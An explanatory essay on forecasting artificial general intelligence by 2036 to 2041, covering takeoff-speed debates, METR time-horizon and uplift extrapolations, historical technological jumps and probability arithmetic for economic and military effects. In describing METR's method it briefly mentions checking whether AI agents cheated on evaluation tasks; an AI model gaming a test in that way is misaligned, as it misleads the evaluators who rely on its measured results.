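# Forecasting an abrupt arrival of artificial general intelligence: economic and military effects by 2036 to 2041, and the signs that would show it

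## What the forecast says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds skilled humans at almost all cognitive work, such as writing software, drafting contracts, planning experiments and running an office. Researchers, company executives and, more recently, defence analysts have tried to forecast when it will arrive and what will follow. Some of them predict that AGI will be feasible within ten to fifteen years, which from December 2026 means 2036 to 2041, and that its arrival will abruptly change the economy and the military balance.

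The forecast contains three claims. The feasibility claim concerns what engineers could build with the methods, computing power and money available at the time, whether or not anyone chooses to. The economic claim is that output then changes abruptly, meaning far more or far faster than the earlier trend would predict. The military claim is that the power of states to fight and deter one another also changes abruptly, by the same standard.

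### Why the claims come apart

Many people accept the feasibility claim. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. It uses a slightly stricter definition: AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Someone can accept that figure without accepting the forecast's other claims.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, separates three stages that forecasters tend to treat as one. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then people use it widely in products and daily work. Finally, its effects on productivity, jobs or security grow large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while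 economists mostly forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long gap between adopting a technology and seeing productivity rise. Gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but opening an account requires much less change than reorganising a firm.

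An abrupt economic change could also leave the military balance roughly where it was, because military power is relative. If output doubled every three years in both the United States and China, both would become far richer, but neither would necessarily gain on the other. The military balance could also shift without an abrupt economic change. A state that used a few thousand copies of a capable system against its rival's computer networks might gain an advantage long before growth figures changed. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie security measures to capabilities because dangerous capabilities can matter before they are widely deployed. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work they cite, argues that the great powers that gained from past technological revolutions were those able to spread a technology through their whole economy, whether or not they invented it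 first. If Ding is right about AGI, military change will have to wait for economic change.

Separating the claims also helps avoid overstating the odds. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of AGI by 2041 and, if it comes, a 40% chance of abrupt economic change. The chance of both is then 28%, and sounding confident about AGI is no reason to raise the 40%.

### Computation, agents and doubling times

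Training computation is the arithmetic that chips perform to produce an AI model. The first and traditionally largest stage is pretraining, in which a developer feeds data into a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer compares the network's predictions with the real data, adjusts the numbers in the direction that should improve accuracy, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. According to 80,000 Hours, the computation used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have roughly tripled what each unit of computation achieves each year. Together, these trends have increased what researchers call effective compute about twelvefold a year.

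Running computation is the computation a finished model uses when it works. Its owner can use it to let the model think longer about one question or to run more copies of the model. OpenAI showed that its 2024 model o1 kept improving on coding problems when it had up to 100 times the usual thinking time. The ability to run more copies is one reason to take abrupt effects seriously, because a company that has trained one good artificial researcher may be able to run a very large number of them soon afterwards.

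An AI agent is a model with a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that carries out a long series of steps towards a goal. It makes a plan, acts, and revises the plan based on the result, repeating this until it finishes or gives up. Small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Steady progress in reliability can therefore look to a customer like a sudden jump from useless to useful.

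Growth compounds in the same way. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, and small differences in *g* lead to large differences in output over a decade.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

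Explosive growth means growth in world output of about 30% a year or more. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

### From the intelligence explosion to defence planning

People have long predicted a transformed world by extrapolating a doubling time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams did this with coal extraction in 1904, and that by 1909 he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner.

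The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a page of extracts. The date was wrong, but that does not refute the mechanism, because nobody built the machine that is supposed to set it off. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, added a social motive, arguing that competitors would stop at nothing to get there first because they had so much to gain.

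Good had left the speed of the explosion open, and people argued about it from 2008 through the following decade, using the term "takeoff". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the debate. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with decades of inventions building on one another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years. He returned to the question in 2013 in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which starts from Good's paragraph. A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed labels that others adopted. As AI Impacts summarizes them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

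Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the case for gradual change in 2018 and made a testable prediction that world output will double within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that almost every impressive invention has a slightly worse predecessor that people already find useful. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before AI that is great at it, and should already be changing the economy by the time the better AI arrives. Yudkowsky answered that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no weaker predecessor, and that regulators may keep mediocre AI out of the economy without being able to stop the dangerous kind. Economic growth would then stay unremarkable until very late.

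Yudkowsky also cited evolution, where a fairly modest enlargement of the brain separates chimpanzees from a species with mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies constantly look for usefulness and would find any easy improvement early. This reply weakens the analogy but doesn't settle the dispute, and Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

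Both sides expected a change that would be abrupt by any ordinary standard, but they disagreed about how much warning the world would get. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff it would double in four years, which requires growth of 19% a year.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that larger training runs and better algorithms would produce AGI between 2027 and 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, he also expected highly capable systems to get past the usual obstacles to adoption by learning on the job and solving their own deployment problems. This second argument matters more here than the dates because it is the main one that connects the claim that AGI is feasible to the claim about its economic effects.

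AGI entered the defence planning literature in 2025. That year, RAND analysts reported on 2024 wargames about the day after AGI, in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. In July 2025, Matan Chorev and Joel Predd published "America Should Assume the Worst About AI" in *Foreign Affairs*. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. The appearance of AGI in a defence plan is therefore good evidence that analysts think it would matter a great deal, but not that they think it is probable.

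### Three camps

By April 2026, when the RAND review came out, the disagreement had settled into recognisable positions. The review describes three camps as ideal types, and real people combine views from more than one. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower bar than "almost all cognitive work". Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked and revised it. They do not claim to have surveyed the literature systematically.

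Scaling maximalists think today's methods will yield AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, given more computation and some help from AI in the research. Sarma and colleagues place Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the scenario *AI 2027* in this camp.

Paradigm shift advocates regard deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as a sound but incomplete foundation for AGI. Those who think a few targeted innovations will fill the gap expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think the gap is fundamental expect it in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world, any grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-4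 answered the question easily not long afterwards. This refutes LeCun's example, but the claim about planning over long periods has to be judged on other evidence.

An economic sceptic can also be a scaling maximalist, accepting that AGI will arrive by 2030 but expecting it to change the economy only in the 2040s or later. Building factories and robots takes time, as does getting regulatory approval, and workers and voters may resist. Firms also have to spend on reorganisation before they benefit from a new technology, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve.

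The forecast of an abrupt arrival by 2036 to 2041 best fits the views of the scaling maximalists, though they would think its dates rather late. The more optimistic paradigm shift advocates could accept the dates but would expect gradual progress. No camp is defined by its view of military power, so none is an obvious defender or critic of the military claim.

### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

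Fisher and Severini, who work in Georgetown University's Department of Government, object to the certainty with which some people hold these views. They argue that to be sure AGI is coming, one must be sure that intelligence is possible without biology, that people could recognise it, that long-run history is a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially rather than level off in an S-curve. Technical knowledge of current systems does not settle these questions. They also warn, in line with Vinge's point about competition, that if AGI ever does become inevitable, it will be in large part because powerful competitors believed it was inevitable.

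Sarma and colleagues see the same loop in computer chips. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of chip improvement and became the industry's planning target, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI likewise attract money and talent to building it.

A self-fulfilling forecast still comes true, so none of this is a reason to lower the odds. But it is a reason to give less weight to agreement among forecasters. Forecasters and people at AI companies move in the same social circles, and five matching dates from people who read one another may carry little more information than one. Skeptics can be wrong too. Fisher and Severini recall that Theodore Modis, the most persistent critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, but adoption in the United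 States has since passed 90%.

### AI in December 2026

The most recent measurements show that AI is very strong at well-defined work and much less dependable elsewhere. METR, which evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 the best models passed 16 hours at a 50% success rate on coding, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, beyond the range of METR's original scale. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about three hours. In October 2026 AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. It still cannot do most jobs, which involve projects lasting weeks or years, loosely defined goals and much coordination with other people.

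## Stating the forecast so that events can refute it

Whether an AI that solves decades-old problems in mathematics but cannot do most jobs counts as AGI depends on the definition. People were already arguing about this at the start of 2026. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who edits the newsletter, disagreed. The definition could not settle their disagreement because it does not specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or who judges.

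A forecast that events can refute needs a measure, a threshold and a date. Here is one possible wording for each of the three claims.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Blind comparison of AI with skilled professionals on a fixed sample of cognitive jobs | AI does as well or better at 95% of them | End of 2041 |
| Economic | World output after inflation | Doubles within four years | Seven years after AGI |
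| Military | Time the nearest rival needs to match or offset the leader's advantage | Longer than the leader needs to exploit it, having been shorter two years before | Seven years after AGI |

Other thresholds would work if the forecaster sets them before the evidence comes in. The military claim also needs judges, since nobody can directly observe how long a rival would need. The last two deadlines run from the arrival of AGI because, if AGI arrived in December 2041, nothing would have time to double that year. A forecaster who predicts the economic effect itself by the end of 2041 has to expect the four-year doubling to begin by the end of 2037.

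### What counts as AGI

The strictest common definition, "top-expert-dominating AI", requires a system to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It includes a system that exists only inside the company that built it, which matters for security. But tests of short tasks can fail to measure whether a system can run a project for months. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework that scores models on ten mental abilities taken from psychology, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores are easy to compare over time, but nobody knows what score would indicate that a model could do an accountant's job.

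Another approach defines the milestone by what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder. This is AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice reflects cost and reliability, which a test score leaves out. But it covers only one occupation, and no company will face it, because a company can keep both its engineers and its AI. Forecasters therefore have to infer the choice from something they can estimate, such as uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers' work. The project estimates that uplift at this milestone would be roughly 20 to 32 times.

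Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoff, measures AI progress by the share of paid work that AI can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The weighting stops a forecaster from counting many trivial tasks as progress. But AI may be able to do a job decades before it actually does it. The forecaster also has to fix the list of jobs and their weights at the start. Automated work tends to become cheap, so if the weights changed with prices, its share of the total would shrink as AI took it over.

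Finally, a forecaster can define AGI by its effect on output. "Transformative AI" often means AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year. Statistical agencies already measure output, so nobody has to judge whether a machine is intelligent. But if AGI is defined as whatever causes 30% growth, the claim that AGI will cause such growth is true by definition. This definition also dates AGI too late for anyone worried about secret military use.

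Broader milestones are harder to check. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need verifiable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' dates too early for broader kinds of AGI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, prefers to name a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes the milestone of a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. This would require machines to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so AI could meet the definition of AGI used here long before reaching that milestone.

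Changing the definition can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Because an occupation consists of tasks, the wording probably accounts for much of the 69-year gap.

One person's forecasts can also differ because they are about different events. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past forecasts of two of its members. Eli Lifland's median was 2041 for "weakly general AI" in 2020 and about 2060 for transformative AI in 2021. Because the two terms describe different events, the gap does not show that he came to expect AI 19 years later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI appears to fall from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the earlier figure is a rough extrapolation from a 40% chance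 of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the later one is a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. Some of the drop may be a real change of mind, but the record is not enough to determine how much.

### How abrupt is abrupt

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* includes a worked example. A trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and now a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For a quantity that grows at a yearly rate *g*, the equivalent formula is

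jump in years = ln(new ÷ old) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) − years elapsed.

AI Impacts looks for jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

Even very fast growth in world output scores low on this scale. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so output that doubled in a single year would be only about 22 years ahead of trend. A large jump would require output to grow twentyfold in a year. The scale suits a sudden change of level, such as a much taller building, but the economic claim concerns a change in the growth rate.

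Under Christiano's 2018 test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in one. A milder version, which could be settled sooner, requires an eight-year doubling (9% growth a year) before the first two-year doubling (41% a year).

*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by AI Impacts, applies the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of world output going far back into prehistory, to see whether a fast takeoff would have precedents. It finds two apparent cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough. Still, the slower doubling did come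 first in the Industrial Revolution, so a fast doubling without a slower one before it would now be the first in about five thousand years.

Smooth progress in AI could still make the forecast fail. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a simple model in which AI can replace people at everything, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which together with ordinary human growth more than doubled the total, so takeoff counts as slow.

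If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, and human output by 3%, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen just 26% over the previous four years. Takeoff would be fast even though AI output had grown smoothly. Christiano's test therefore measures how much warning the growth statistics would give, which is useful to a government but is little help to an engineer who wants to know whether AI itself will improve in jumps. The test also has no deadline, and it can't be settled until output has doubled within four years or less. The economic claim in the table therefore has a date, and its threshold is a four-year doubling, which both sides of the debate would call a huge change.

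A military advantage can be measured by how long a rival would need to match or offset it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by how much fields such as materials and robotics advance in each calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. If AI sped up these fields enough, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would probably let the leading country impose its will on everyone else.

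A rival following the same path six months behind would reach the leader's present position in six months, however wide the gap in capability. The lead therefore matters only if the leader can exploit it before then. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in 1945 but did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949.

A rival can offset an advantage more quickly than it can match it in some cases. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* recalls the cost-exchange ratio from Cold War debates about missile defence, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If a decoy costs a tenth as much as the interceptor needed to stop it, a rival with no missile defence of its own can still neutralise the leader's.

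### What past technologies suggest

AI Impacts also used its measure to look for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It gathered about ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, among other sources, and pursued those for which it could find data. This left 38 trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events produced a large, robust jump in at least one of them:

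- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in ship size
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables, in message speed
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in travel speed
- the George Washington Bridge, in bridge span
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, in altitude
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power per kilogram
- the intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon
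- a ceramic superconductor, in the warmest temperature at which a material superconducts

Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

Nuclear weapons are the most cited example of a sudden technological jump in arguments about AI. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about that trend.

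The first atomic bombs brought a jump in explosive power but did not make it cheaper. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive, or $111,000 with the Manhattan Project's costs included. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online analysis, estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths. A forecaster who predicts an abrupt military change therefore has to say whether it will be in power, cost or the ability to win a war.

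The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which also fits the earlier data. Forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate should therefore say in advance which curve they will treat as the trend.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became steadily faster after 1903 but did not have the range to compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Steadily improving AI could likewise affect the economy abruptly once it can work unsupervised, and a careful observer might be able to predict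 this.

The study found a large, robust jump in 32% of its trends, but that rate is too high for a trend that nobody has singled out. AI Impacts (2015) treats the study's results as a loose upper bound because the study went looking for jumps. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, another LessWrong post, explains that the 32% applies only to trends that someone had suggested and that had looked promising on a quick check. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1.5% over fifteen years, and the same selection inflates that figure.

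Large jumps, robust or not, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, but in none of the six trends in a product's overall performance. World output is closer to overall performance, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in it, though six trends is a small sample.

The study better supports a claim about growth rates. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump of some size. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. These figures are good evidence that abrupt change sometimes happens, but they cannot be used to estimate a probability for AGI, because none of the 38 technologies could take over the research that improved it.

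### Multiplying the claims together

A forecaster might give AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2041 and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of abrupt economic change and a 30% chance of abrupt military change. If the two changes are independent once AGI exists, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 8.4%.

Abrupt economic change and abrupt military change are probably not independent. Faster AI research would make both more likely, and if Ding is right, military power depends on how widely the economy uses AI. Suppose that abrupt economic change raises the chance of abrupt military change to 60%, and that without it the chance is only 10%. The overall chance of abrupt military change is still 30%, since 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, but the probability of each combination of outcomes changes.

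| Outcome | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, both changes abrupt | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| AGI, only the economy abrupt | 19.6% | 11.2% |
| AGI, only military power abrupt | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| AGI, neither abrupt | 29.4% | 37.8% |
| No AGI by 2041 | 30% | 30% |

The chance of the full forecast has doubled, although the forecaster's estimate for each separate claim has not changed. The chance that AGI brings at least one abrupt change has fallen from 40.6% to 32.2%. Even the strongest possible link between the economic and military changes could not raise the chance of the full forecast above 21%, the chance of AGI with abrupt military change.

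### Medians and missing conditions

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of having happened. Someone whose median for AGI is 2035 thinks it is as likely to arrive after that year, or never, as it is to arrive by then, so if it hadn't arrived by 2036, that would be weak evidence against their forecast. The most likely single year, called the mode, can be much earlier than the median. A forecaster might give 2029 a 12% chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2034.

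Several newspapers confused these figures in their coverage of *AI 2027*. They compared the old mode with the output of a newer model when every input was set to its median, which can differ from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. A forecast is easier to refute if it gives several points, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2050. If AGI had still not arrived in 2050, that would count against the forecast.

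Readers also tend to overlook the condition attached to a forecast date. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention or other slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Sarma and colleagues likewise largely assume that investment and progress continue on their current path.

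A slowdown would affect the feasibility claim as well as the others, because what engineers can build in 2041 depends on the methods and chips available by then. Suppose the 70% in the example applies only if progress continues at full speed, and the forecaster sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would cut it to 20%. The overall chance of AGI by 2041 is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20%, or 57.5%. If the economic and military changes are correlated as before, the chance of the full forecast falls from 16.8% to 13.8%.

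## Estimating when AGI becomes feasible

The 70% chance of AGI by 2041 in these examples was only illustrative. Forecasters make real estimates by extrapolating some measure of AI's progress, such as the length of task it can complete or how much it speeds up programmers, or by asking well-informed people for their best guess. Most published dates combine the two methods.

### Time horizons

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation updates as new models come out, its staff pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. They take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. They then have an AI agent attempt the same task six times, check whether it cheated, and fit a curve to the results for all the tasks:

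chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model may be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

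The curve also gives an estimate of performance at higher reliability. If a model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours, its 99% horizon would be under four minutes. This is only an extrapolation, as METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But it could explain why a company might give such a model a two-day project and still check everything it produces.

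Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. Using the larger suite, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old suite gives 165 days since 2023, so some of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks.

Models were also becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Weeks later METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks that the model could not do. METR had timed people on only five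 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, gives results from a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The horizon is now near the top of the range that Cotra had thought likely.

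The results were much weaker on open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

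The way companies train models explains part of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a program or a proof quickly, so it can grade many attempts. Nobody can grade a choice of research direction until the research produces results, which may take a year. METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend, so the 3.6-month doubling time is weak evidence of how soon AI will have good judgement.

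Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that time horizons would grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no clear slowdown, although the change in tasks could hide a small one.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift the dates by only about four months, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at the current pace. It would be more serious if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because that would distort the doubling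 time too. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

A larger problem is that nobody knows which horizon would amount to AGI. Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. It would then reach longer targets on these dates:

| Target horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
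| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |

Every date in the table falls before 2036, although the choice of target moves the date by almost three years at the recent pace and about five at the old one. Someone who expects AGI only around 2041 must therefore think either that the trend will slow sharply or that no horizon on METR's tasks amounts to AGI.

There are good reasons to think the latter. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, unlike most jobs. The people it times are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds even to the Automated Coder.

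Other forecasters expect the trend to steepen. Someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may come more easily. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. But an exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

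### Uplift and revenue

Because the required horizon is so uncertain, the AI Futures Project now gives more weight to uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast engineers work, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1, the extra speed. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *D* months, then

months remaining = *D* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)).

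In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the Automated Coder and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Inputs changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
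| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | March 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 100 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift 4, doubling 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| Uplift 1.04, doubling 10 months, 32 needed | 96 | August 2034 |

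The ten-month doubling time and the uplift of 100 are arbitrary stress tests, but the other values come from the project's evidence. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats the bottom of that range as roughly a lower bound because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. The uplift of 32 comes from the project's full model.

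The date depends most directly on the doubling time, *D*. Doubling *D* doubles the wait, while the two uplift figures enter only through a logarithm. But the evidence for *D* is weak. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model in use at the time of the later survey, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion each time, the doubling time stays the same.

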